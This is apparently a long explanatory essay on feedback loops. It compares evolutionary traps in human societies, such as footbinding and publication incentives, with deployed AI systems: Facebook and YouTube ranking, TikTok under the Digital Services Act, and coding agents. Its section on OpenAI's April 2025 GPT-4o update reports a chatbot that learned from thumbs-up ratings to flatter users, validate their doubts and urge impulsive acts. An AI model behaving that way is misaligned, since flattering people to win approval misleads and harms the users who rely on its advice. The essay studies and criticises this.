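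The first outcome is stable even though people without the harmful trait are fitter. When nearly everyone has the trait, those without it almost always marry someone who has it. In the example, only 35% of these couples' children grow up without the trait, and it would have to be 50% for the group without it to keep its share if both groups were equally fit. Being 25% fitter (1 ÷ 0.8) doesn't make up the difference, so the group's share falls each generation to 87.5% of what it was (2 × 0.35 × 1.25).

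H. Clark Barrett and Josh Armstrong argue more broadly for pessimism in *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand*. Evolutionary theorists call behaviour adaptive if the individual could do no better by acting differently in the same surroundings. Behaviour can therefore be adaptive in bad surroundings. Families caught in a cycle of revenge killings might all be much safer if they all stopped, but a family that stops alone may look like an easy target, so taking revenge can be adaptive.

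Barrett and Armstrong also describe people who compete to prove their religious devotion through ever more demanding displays, and an American healthcare system that most participants might want to change but cannot change alone. Copying makes this worse in some models, because a group that follows the majority can persist with unsuitable practices until it dies out. Barrett and Armstrong think climate change has the same structure as a revenge cycle. Annual carbon dioxide emissions rose from about 6 billion tons in 1960 to about 35 billion, and each company or country that cuts back alone bears the cost while others keep competing.

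Intervention can also fail. Governments and companies set up carbon offsets to reward projects that reduce emissions, but these schemes have issued credits for many projects that didn't reduce them. Even so, Barrett and Armstrong favour deliberate policy, and they don't claim that human niche construction generally ends badly. They think the concept alone justifies neither optimism nor pessimism. Their examples illustrate how harm can become stable but don't measure how often it does.

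### Why competition between groups may not help

Societies sometimes escape bad practices because groups with better practices grow faster or other groups copy those practices. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, accept that such competition can produce good local management. They cite rival gangs of lobstermen, whose fierce competition seems to have improved cooperation within each gang. But they argue that the same process works against solutions to global problems.

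Suppose a village owns a lake, and fishing less costs it 10 but saves fish worth 30. It gains 20, so it should prosper, and its neighbours may copy it. Now suppose 100 countries share an atmosphere. One country's restraint costs it 10 and produces benefits worth 30, spread evenly over all 100, so it gets back 0.3 and loses 9.7. If all 100 showed restraint, each would gain 20, as the village did, but competition between countries favours those that show no restraint.

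Waring and colleagues add that rules for managing an environment usually emerge only after a society has grown large enough to enforce them. Fines for pollution, for example, tend to be stronger within countries than between them. Because there is only one planet to manage, competition can't produce good rules for managing it. It could in principle do so if there were many societies, each with its own planet, and badly managed planets lost out to better ones.

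Waring and colleagues' data fit this account but are weak evidence for it. Countries that score higher on an index of income, education and life expectancy emit more carbon per person, and large companies with more revenue emit more in total. Waring and colleagues infer that both kinds of group are probably under selection for higher emissions. But richer countries might emit more because their citizens buy more, even if emissions never helped those countries compete.

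The Montreal Protocol is the obvious counterexample, since governments agreed to it even though almost all of them had a reason to let others bear the cost. Waring and colleagues list it among existing global rules, and they acknowledge that models of group competition leave out foresight. Stopping climate change would also take far less cooperation than merging humanity into a single society. Their argument therefore gives a reason to think that people will have to negotiate global solutions, because competition between groups won't produce them, but it doesn't show that such solutions are impossible.

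In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) ask whether humanity is caught in an *evolutionary trap*. This is a severe form of adaptive lag in which a response that used to serve an animal well becomes harmful when its surroundings change. *Evolution and sustainability*, which summarises the work, gives the example of seabirds that eat floating plastic.

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues identify 14 traps for humanity, including short-termism, overconsumption and dependence on infrastructure that is hard to replace. They judge that 12 of the 14 could already be at an advanced stage, with a high risk of becoming hard to reverse. They also found that one trap often strengthened another and rarely weakened it. These are researchers' judgments from a mapping exercise, not measurements, and a different group might draw up a different list. The interactions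 matter because a society that deals with one problem at a time may find that the others bring it back.

### Footbinding, a trap that ended

For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet. A mother would bend the girl's smaller toes under the sole and wrap the foot tightly, usually when the girl was a young child. Binding caused years of pain, and many women could never walk normally again.

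In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that families who bound their daughters' feet were caught in a convention. He traced footbinding to the imperial court, where powerful men wanted to be sure their wives and concubines were faithful. Families who hoped to marry their daughters into higher ranks copied it, and it spread down through society. Once almost everyone did it, an unbound daughter would struggle to find a husband.

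To see why no family could stop footbinding alone, suppose parents value a good marriage for their daughter at 10 and an unharmed daughter at 3. Binding gets them 10 whichever brides other families accept. Refusing gets them 3 if other families accept only brides with bound feet, and 13 if they accept any bride. Every family would be better off if families accepted any bride, but no family can bring that about just by leaving its own daughter's feet unbound.

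Mackie thought reformers broke the convention by getting families to change together. They formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. An association only needed enough families for their children to be able to marry each other, and after that, each family that joined made it easier for the next one. The reformers also told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet, and explained the advantages of natural feet.

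The convention account predicts that such a practice could last for centuries and then end quickly, because people's support for it depends on what they expect others to do. Mackie cites figures from Ding county, a rural area south of Beijing, where the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% to zero in about thirty years.

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates explain the end of footbinding differently in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), which draws on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women from Chinese villages. They argue that binding kept young girls sitting still at tedious work such as spinning and weaving, which earned money for the household. When cheap factory thread and cloth made this handwork unprofitable, parents had less reason to bind their daughters' feet. On their account, when footbinding ended in each village should depend more on when handwork declined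 there than on whether reformers arrived.

Bossen, Gates and colleagues also compared the marriages of rural women with and without bound feet, and in most places found no sign that binding helped women marry into richer families. This counts against the idea that parents bound their daughters' feet to get them a better match. But it doesn't fully refute Mackie, whose account can work if parents merely feared that an unbound daughter would marry badly. Many of the women also grew up when the practice was collapsing, so unbound feet may no longer have been much of a disadvantage.

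Factory goods, roads, schools and reformers' ideas often reached a place around the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Both accounts could also be partly right, since parents who no longer needed a daughter's spinning would have found it easier to join a pledge.

This disagreement affects what we can learn from footbinding about correction. If Mackie is right, people recognised a trap and organised to escape it. If Bossen and Gates are right, the change was largely a by-product of industry, and the practice may not have been a trap for the parents. The household gained from a girl's work while she bore the pain, and she was too young to have a say.

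### How counting publications can select for poor science

Scientists work in an environment they made, in which hiring and funding depend heavily on published papers, a proxy for knowledge. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue that rewarding this proxy can make research methods worse even if no scientist cheats or slacks off.

Suppose two labs each test 20 hypotheses a year, of which two are true, and each lab detects a true one 80% of the time. The careful lab wrongly confirms 5% of the false hypotheses, while the careless lab confirms 30%. If journals publish only positive results, the average year looks like this:

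| | True findings | False findings | Papers | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 36% |
| Careless lab | 1.6 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 77% |

The careless lab discovers nothing that the careful lab misses, but publishes nearly three times as many papers. Careful work also takes longer, which would widen the gap. The careless lab's students are more likely to get jobs, and they will probably keep using the methods they learned in the lab.

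Smaldino and McElreath simulated a community of labs that compete in this way. *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, which uses a later version of the model, describes the selection rule. At each step, the oldest lab in one random sample closes, and the lab with the most publications in another random sample founds a new lab. The new lab inherits the founder's false-positive rate with a small random change. This closely resembles the outer loop of population-based training, with publications as the score.

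In the original simulation, selection for high output led to poorer methods and more false discoveries. Letting labs repeat each other's studies slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, a separate team rebuilt the model independently and got the same main result. This makes a programming error an unlikely explanation, but reproducing the model's result can't show that real science works that way.

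Smaldino and McElreath's evidence from real science is a review of *statistical power*, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. They found that power in the behavioural sciences had not improved in 60 years, despite repeated warnings, and averaged only about 24% for small effects. If poor methods came only from misunderstanding, decades of explanation should have helped. The persistence of low power fits their account, but larger studies also cost more, and researchers might have kept running small ones for that reason alone.

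In the later model, *Open science and modified funding lotteries* finds that funders can reduce false discoveries by drawing winners at random from proposals that meet a standard of rigour. Publishing negative results and improving peer review also help, but they are less likely to change how labs work unless funding is tied to rigour. With such a lottery, labs are still under pressure to publish but are also rewarded for good methods.

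### Why proxies tend to fail under pressure

Complicated goals are often impractical to pursue directly, as *The sterile society* explains, so people and organisations use proxies, which are simpler signals that usually go along with the goal. They can choose a proxy because it is convenient. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of the *h*-index, a measure of a scientist's output based on citation counts, which its inventor recommended partly because anyone could look it up easily. The same work also gives reasons why metrics fail, including weak correlation with the goal, incentives that break the correlation, and confusion about the goal itself.

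Yohan John and colleagues (2023) offer a general theory in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. A regulator rewards agents according to a proxy for its goal. If the proxy is imperfect, agents who raise it without serving the goal do better, so the proxy becomes a worse guide to the goal. The rats in the title are from colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails and people responded by breeding rats. In evolution, a peahen that chooses mates by their tails can also act as the regulator.

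Selection at a higher level can stop the decline. A company that pays its sales staff for each phone call may get many useless calls, but it will also lose money, and rivals with better measures may replace it. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that theories of honest signalling usually assume something like this, because they treat the market as automatically rewarding the real goal. A goal such as scientific truth lacks this protection, because no market shuts down a whole academic field for false findings, at least not quickly. Waring and colleagues' problem with the planet is similar, since both cases have too few rivals for selection to weed out failures.

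In a reply published in the same journal as the theory, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argued that a diverse and changing pool of agents makes proxy failure less damaging, presumably because a single trick is less likely to take over. In another reply, Wendy Higgins and colleagues applied the theory to psychology and described a trade-off in which making a measure easier to read can make it less faithful to what it measures. Neither reply rejects the main idea, but they suggest that how fast a proxy fails depends on how people design it and who competes over it. The pressure that John and colleagues describe would then create a risk of failure without determining when it happens.

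### What separates traps from repaired harms

A harmful environment is much easier to repair if whoever changes first benefits, even when the change is expensive. When a US city filtered its water, typhoid deaths fell among its own residents, whatever other cities did. But a lab that adopts stricter methods publishes fewer papers than its rivals and may not survive.

If the first to change loses, people have to change together, and the number needed matters. According to Mackie, a few families could start because they only needed to find marriage partners for their children. A funding body can do something similar for the labs it supports. A country can't protect its own part of the atmosphere separately. Governments still managed to protect the ozone layer, partly because companies could replace the harmful chemicals at a bearable cost, which reduced the temptation to hold out.

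The outcome also depends on whether the harm affects which practices spread. City officials counted typhoid deaths and had to answer for the figures, so the harm from a bad water supply showed up in them. But a false finding adds to a publication count just as a true one does. The harm may also have no effect on what spreads when one group benefits and another suffers, as when girls did the spinning that paid for their families' food.

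These conditions come from a few well-known cases, and they don't establish how long a trap will last. In Mackie's account, reformers needed a plan for leaving the convention, but if Bossen and Gates are right, textile mills did more to end footbinding than the reformers' pledges did. Nobody built the mills to end footbinding, and parents might have gone on binding their daughters' feet for as long as handwork paid.

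## What has corrected feedback loops in deployed AI systems?

Companies that run recommenders and chatbots have changed their systems several times after finding that they rewarded the wrong thing, and European regulators are now trying to force further changes. In principle, if a harm lowers the score a system is optimised for, optimisation could correct it. Otherwise, someone has to notice the harm and override the score.

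### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

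Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to identify a second motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

Facebook approximated meaningful interaction by giving points to each response a post received. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji 5 and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. The company built the first version in just over a month, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

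Without the multipliers, a family photo with 100 likes and two long comments scores 160 points, while a post with 20 likes that starts an argument of 20 long comments scores 620.

Publishers noticed the problem within months. In autumn 2018 the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One post mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other, while its articles on animals and self-care struggled. BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain because it had lost traffic after the change, but Facebook's own researchers heard much the same from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new algorithm.

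If the party was right, this was auto-induced distributional shift that worked through writers, because the algorithm had changed the supply of posts it would later choose from. Feed experiments on individual users miss this kind of effect. Its size is uncertain because the evidence comes from what parties and publishers told Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the rise followed clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain it without any change in ranking. In FOX Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a Facebook spokesperson pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

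Facebook had mixed evidence on whether the change had worked. The decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. But when data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse.

Repair was slow and partial. In spring 2020, nearly two years after those surveys, Facebook weakened one part of the formula for posts about health and civic matters. This part boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares, and in early tests, weakening it had reduced the spread of false content. Staff thought the formula was doing damage and proposed extending the change to other topics. Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to a memo by the employee who briefed him, he would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a loss on the score for meaningful social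 interactions.

In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. User surveys prompted the change, which also followed public criticism of Facebook's part in the events leading to the US Capitol riot that January.

Facebook later reversed part of its effort to limit political content. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that it would treat political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts and rank them using signals such as likes and views. This doesn't necessarily bring back the 2018 formula, but it shows that undoing a correction can be as easy for a company as making it.

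### YouTube's three measures

YouTube has changed its main proxy for what viewers want more than once, as one of its engineers explained in a 2021 post. By 2011 the company had learned that clicks were a poor guide, since someone looking for highlights of a tennis match might click on several misleading videos before finding them. In 2012 it added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube accepted the loss because it thought viewers were getting more value.

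Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people regretted some of the hours they spent watching. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts the time spent on a video as *valued watch time* only if the viewer gives it four or five stars.

Suppose people watch one video for 20 minutes on average and 30% of them rate it highly, while they watch another for 10 minutes on average and 80% rate it highly. The first video gets twice as much watch time per viewer. But if high and low raters watch for equally long, it gets only 6 valued minutes per viewer, meaning minutes watched by people who rate it highly, while the second gets 8.

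Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict what they would have answered. YouTube checks the predictions against real answers that it kept out of the training data. This check is useful, but it can't detect differences between people who answer surveys and those who don't.

Sources date the change slightly differently. A spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2019) said that YouTube had changed the algorithm in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, while a news report carried by Arab News describes a survey-based feature that arrived in January 2017. The correction came about four years after YouTube adopted watch time, and it was incomplete, since the Arab News report says that maximising viewing time was still YouTube's chief goal. YouTube's help page still lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the algorithm's two stated goals.

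Surveys measure what viewers value after watching, so they can't distinguish a video that served viewers well from one that misled them. YouTube's engineers admitted this when they introduced the surveys. A viewer who believes the moon landing was a hoax may sincerely rate a video about it as one of the best of the week, and the system will recommend it more widely. Carroll and colleagues' final reward has the same flaw.

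In 2019 YouTube began demoting some of these videos, regardless of what their viewers think of them. Human evaluators, including doctors for medical topics, judge whether content is misleading or potentially harmful, and a model trained on their judgments identifies such "borderline" videos across the site. YouTube reports a 70% fall in the time US viewers spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. The figure is YouTube's own, and the company also decides what counts as borderline. The figure also does not show whether viewers' beliefs changed.

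### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbots had also learned to please users when trained on the same kind of rating.

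Before the release, the results of OpenAI's checks were mostly reassuring:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of real users | They seemed to like the model |
| Experts who talked to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

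OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a weak safeguard because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used in training the model. If a model learns to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people, it will score better in a trial that counts those ratings.

OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the new model, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night staff changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. They began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later, about five days after the release began.

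OpenAI could act this quickly because it had the old model ready. But restoring it would not undo the consequences for someone who had quit a job or ended a relationship on the withdrawn model's advice.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when a model's measured results look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that users come to regret, but it could make things worse for those who come to depend on it, since their satisfaction may stay high.

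Users can also resist changes to a system they are used to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. These users may have preferred GPT-4o's warmer style, so the protests are not evidence that they missed being flattered. The protests do make user demand a doubtful test of whether a company should withdraw a model.

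### Ranking posts by who agrees on them

Outside researchers have proposed replacing the proxy, for example with *bridging-based ranking*, which favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 90 of 100 left-wing readers like one post but only 5 of 100 right-wing readers do, while another post gets 45 likes from the left and 40 from the right. A feed that ranks by total likes puts the first post on top, 95 to 85. A bridging feed might score each post by its likes from the less enthusiastic group, which puts the second post on top, 40 to 5.

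Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by what users say they want left attacks on the other side about as common as before. Bridging could fix this. X already uses a form of it for Community Notes, the corrections that users write for other people's posts. It shows a note only if raters who have tended to disagree in the past both find it helpful. But bridging may also hold back a true post that is unwelcome to one side.

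Jonathan Stray and colleagues set up the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design better rankings and test them on volunteers' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds through a browser extension. Such a trial can show that a new ranking is better for the volunteers, but it doesn't correct anything for other users unless the company adopts the ranking. Like other feed experiments, it also doesn't measure how people who write posts would respond to the new ranking.

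### Users who train their own feeds

Many people try to correct a recommender themselves. Sarah Cen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) by building a music player and telling participants different things about how it chose songs. People who thought it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who thought it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they behaved strategically on real platforms, and some said they ignored content they liked to avoid seeing too much of it. The laboratory task might have made participants pay more attention to the algorithm than they normally would, but their survey answers suggest that the habit is fairly common.

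This behaviour can improve a user's feed but make the model's estimate of the user's tastes less accurate. Imagine that Maria would enjoy 80% of the cooking videos a site offers her, but skips half of those because each click fills her feed with similar ones. She clicks on only 40%, so the model underestimates her interest in cooking. If engineers then change the algorithm so that one click no longer has this effect, Maria may click on 80%, twice the share forecast from her old clicks.

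The error can spread to other people. YouTube recommends videos partly by comparing viewers with similar habits, so a site that works this way might show fewer cooking videos to people who resemble Maria but don't play her game. Some corrections are possible. YouTube says its system gives less weight to a person's shares if they share every video they watch, including those they rate poorly. This works because the ratings provide a second measure of what the person thinks, but there may be no such measure for the videos Maria skips.

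Users also can't correct a system that gives their choices little weight. European regulators have made this complaint about TikTok, which has a "not interested" button for people who want to see less of something.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024 (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*). Its strictest rules, two of which directly concern feedback loops, cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

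At least once a year, these platforms must assess the *systemic risks* that arise from how they design and run their services, including their recommenders. These include risks to elections, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. Each platform must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the risks it finds.

They must also offer at least one version of each recommender without *profiling*, which is the automated processing of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The law does not require this version to be the default.

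The European Commission, which enforces these rules on the largest platforms, made several preliminary findings about addictive design in 2026. In February it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications (Computer Weekly, *European Commission*). In July it made similar objections to Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

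The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, of 6 November, describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission thinks this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It also found that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. Someone who watches an upsetting video to the end and then presses "not interested" may therefore keep getting similar ones.

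The Commission's suggested remedies would change the proxy, for example by no longer using viewing time to choose videos and by relying more on what users explicitly ask for. An unnamed EU official admitted that the target was TikTok's engagement-based business model (The Straits Times, *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed*). TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Boston 25 News, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

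Independent evidence for the first half of this loop is fairly good. Stray and colleagues cite studies in which automated accounts that watched unhealthy weight-loss videos were then shown more of them. These accounts watch more rigidly than people do, so a real person's feed may not shift as far. They also can't be used to measure effects on mental health, so the Commission's claim about harm needs evidence from people.

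The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding about the algorithm. TikTok can still respond, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By late November 2026 the Commission had not fined TikTok under the Act, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). It had fined X about £104 million in December 2025 over verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not over its feed.

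The Commission has had more success with features that are easy to specify. On 30 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, it made binding Meta's promise to let users reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Anyone can check this by counting clicks, but a regulator needs data from inside the company to know whether a feed still draws people into harmful material. The Commission's case about addictive design on Facebook and Instagram was still open then, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

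### How many people choose the other feed

The law gives TikTok users the option of a feed without personalisation, but very few seem to use it. Infobae reports that an unnamed European Commission official told Politico the share was 0.2%. TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to the Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), so this would be about 340,000 people.

The other 99.8% may not all prefer the personalised feed. Many probably do, since a feed that ignores their interests may be dull, but people tend to keep default settings, as most of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had done, and many may not know they have a choice. Social Mag's *TikTok : la Commission européenne accuse l'algorithme de violer le DSA* says that the Commission considers the option almost impossible for most users to find, although other coverage of the finding does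 not mention this.

The choice between the two feeds also doesn't suit someone who likes personal recommendations but wants fewer videos about dieting, because they would have to give up all personalisation to avoid one topic. A "not interested" button that strongly affected recommendations would help them much more.

The alternative feed exists because of the law. When TikTok introduced it in 2023, a spokesperson said the company had no plans to offer it outside the EU (Tubefilter, 2023).

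### Did the optimised measure drive any of the repairs?

The best evidence for self-correction comes from YouTube. In 2015 its staff noticed sensational tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and took steps to demote them. Demoting such content was better for viewers, and the company says it also raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits.

Even so, the recommender had not found this improvement by itself, despite years with watch time as one of its main signals. Perhaps the videos held people's attention for a few minutes but made them less likely to come back, which a system with a short horizon would miss. People had to notice the videos and try the change before they could use the measure to confirm that it worked.

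In the other cases, the correction went against the measure in use. Views fell when YouTube adopted watch time as its measure, and OpenAI withdrew a model that had done well with its test users. Facebook's staff had a remedy for divisive posts, but using it widely conflicted with the score they had to protect. Each correction depended on people who had other evidence, such as a survey, a complaint or an expert's unease, and the authority to act on it.

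A company can also track whether people keep using its product, though this measure is slower. One Facebook employee said in a training video that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them". That may be true of misleading videos or a feed full of quarrels, but it is much less likely to be true of compulsive use, where the harm is that people stay. The measure fails for a different reason on the invented news site, where the moderate readers do leave but the site's accuracy then improves.

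Pressure from outside the company mattered most where a correction threatened revenue. OpenAI rolled back to an earlier model without a regulator forcing it to, and doing so cost it little. Facebook received internal warnings for years, and made its broader change to political content once it also faced public criticism. TikTok is contesting a demand to stop using viewing time, which may account for much of its feed's appeal.

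## How far does the comparison between AI systems and human societies hold?

People corrected Facebook's feed, YouTube's recommendations and ChatGPT, although the systems' own training had helped cause the problems. Anyone who compares such systems with niche construction therefore has to decide whether the people or the system corresponds to the organism that changes its environment, such as a beaver.

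### Is AI the beaver or the dam?

On the *beaver reading*, the AI system is the constructor. A recommender changes its audience, and retraining then fits the recommender to the audience it has changed. On the *dam reading*, people are the constructors and AI is something they have built, like a town or a canal. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on AI and language, cites a version of this view from Henry Farrell and colleagues, who regard large models as cultural and social technologies comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

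The two readings differ on who can correct harm. Laland and Brown argue that people build what suits them and usually change it when it hurts them. On the beaver reading of the invented news site, a low loss is the recommender's equivalent of thriving. Driving moderate readers away lowers the loss, so the recommender has suffered no harm to correct. The lost readers are in the same position as golden lion tamarins in a logged forest, and Laland and Brown never claimed that builders look after animals in that position. Correction has to come from the engineers, who choose which models to keep and copy, much as dog breeders choose which dogs to breed. If the engineers select for the wrong trait, the models can't correct that mistake.

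If the recommender is compared to a dam that people built, the site is more like a town whose residents can add drains. This view is more hopeful, but it treats "people" as a single party, when the publisher built the recommender and the readers have to live with its effects.

A recommender can be both the beaver and the dam, because a company builds it and it can then change its audience in ways nobody at the company chose. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how AI affects which cultural traits spread and how human preferences affect which machine behaviour survives. Treating the system as the beaver is more useful for working out what a feedback loop will do if nobody intervenes, while treating it as the dam is more useful for working out who could intervene.

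### Do AI systems construct their own niches?

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the beaver reading to coding agents, programs that read, write and run code over many steps. Two of the three authors work for the company Ekta. They argue that Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, reshapes the codebases it works on, creating new possibilities for its own later work. They also describe a project in which AI agents made 110 improvements in 12 hours to the code for training a small language model.

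In each task, Claude Code takes an average of 21.2 actions, such as opening a file or running a program, without human help. The longest 0.1% of its stretches of unassisted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Under Laland and colleagues' test, a change to the surroundings counts as niche construction only if it also alters selection on some population. For coding agents, this could mean that the code one version writes affects which later version developers prefer. Baciak and colleagues give examples of changed surroundings but don't measure any effect on selection. Researchers could look for such an effect by testing successive agents on two similar codebases, one maintained for a year by agents and the other by people. If the agents ranked differently on the two, the earlier agents' work would have changed what counts as a good agent.

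The evidence is better for text, because experiments on model collapse show that a model's output can change what later models learn. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a niche-construction problem, although it doesn't model the feedback loop. It raises the possibility of a model becoming very faithful to a world that other models partly created.

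*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) does model the loop, using very simple programs that predict each word from the few before it. Chance changes the public record, as it did with the dumpling recipe, and so do decisions about what to publish. Later models learn from the altered record. People can intervene through those publishing decisions, but the simple version of the model leaves out the platforms that amplify some texts over others.

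### What people build, and who has to adapt to it

Pedreschi and colleagues define *human-AI coevolution* as a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. They accept that people also coevolved with the printing press, radio and television, and that librarians and friends have always steered people's choices. In their view, AI recommenders differ in how widespread, persuasive and fast they are, how complex their interactions with users become, and how full a record they leave. This is plausible, but they were reviewing existing research and didn't measure any of these features against older technologies. They found only a handful of studies that analysed the feedback loop rather than just one-way influence.

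Pedreschi and colleagues give the example of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. In 2017 Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways and through the town's narrow, hilly streets, until residents could not get out of their driveways. The routes were meant to save each driver time, but a traffic simulation they cite found that navigation services may increase travel time and carbon dioxide emissions once enough drivers use them.

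The philosophy paper *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* focuses on people who, like Leonia's residents, must adapt to what others have built. It defines a *technological niche disruption* as a process in which technology interrupts or overturns a person's or group's settled way of dealing with their surroundings. For example, mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart working after all brain activity had stopped. This upset the old distinction between life and death, and people developed the concept of brain death in response.

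The paper describes three ways to respond to a disruption, which also apply to someone with a harmful feed:

- **Move away:** Leave the platform, and perhaps lose touch with friends who stay.
- **Adapt oneself:** Learn which videos to skip so that the feed doesn't fill with similar ones.
- **Change the surroundings:** Get the platform to rank videos differently, which hardly any user can do alone.

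People differ greatly in the money, skill and influence they can bring to these responses. The paper therefore argues that the same technology can help some people and harm others, and can deepen existing inequalities. It supports this with other researchers' findings on subjects such as firearms and image-based abuse, but has no new data. The argument helps identify who might be unable to adapt, but it can't establish how often technologies leave people worse off.

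People also decide which of a machine's ideas to keep. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine culture* that machines now affect all three parts of cultural evolution by producing new ideas, passing ideas on and selecting among them. For instance, chatbots pass on what they have learned from human text, and recommenders affect whom people learn from.

Experiments suggest that a machine's influence doesn't always last. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people in one study copied an AI's solution that was unintuitive but better than their own, yet later learners didn't adopt it. Brinkmann (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, reports that strategies discovered by machines can persist in human groups only if people can learn them, pass them on and recognise that they work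 better. These conditions filter out some machine strategies, but one with an obvious immediate benefit could still persist even if it caused hidden harm later.

### Seven points of comparison

The main similarities and differences are as follows:

| | Human societies | Deployed AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes the environment | Many people, mostly for their own use | A few companies, whose users and writers then adapt |
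| What later generations inherit | Land, buildings, practices and genes | Audiences, text, code, stored data and models |
| What selection favours | Survival and offspring, and practices that people copy | High scores on measures such as clicks |
| How many independent variants exist | Many societies, at least in the past | Few large systems, often with shared data and methods |
| How fast the loop runs | Years to many generations | Sometimes days, though repairs can take years |
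| Who bears the harm | Often the builders and their descendants | Mostly users and bystanders |
| Who can act | Whoever knows the cause and has an alternative | Mainly the company, or a government that can compel it |

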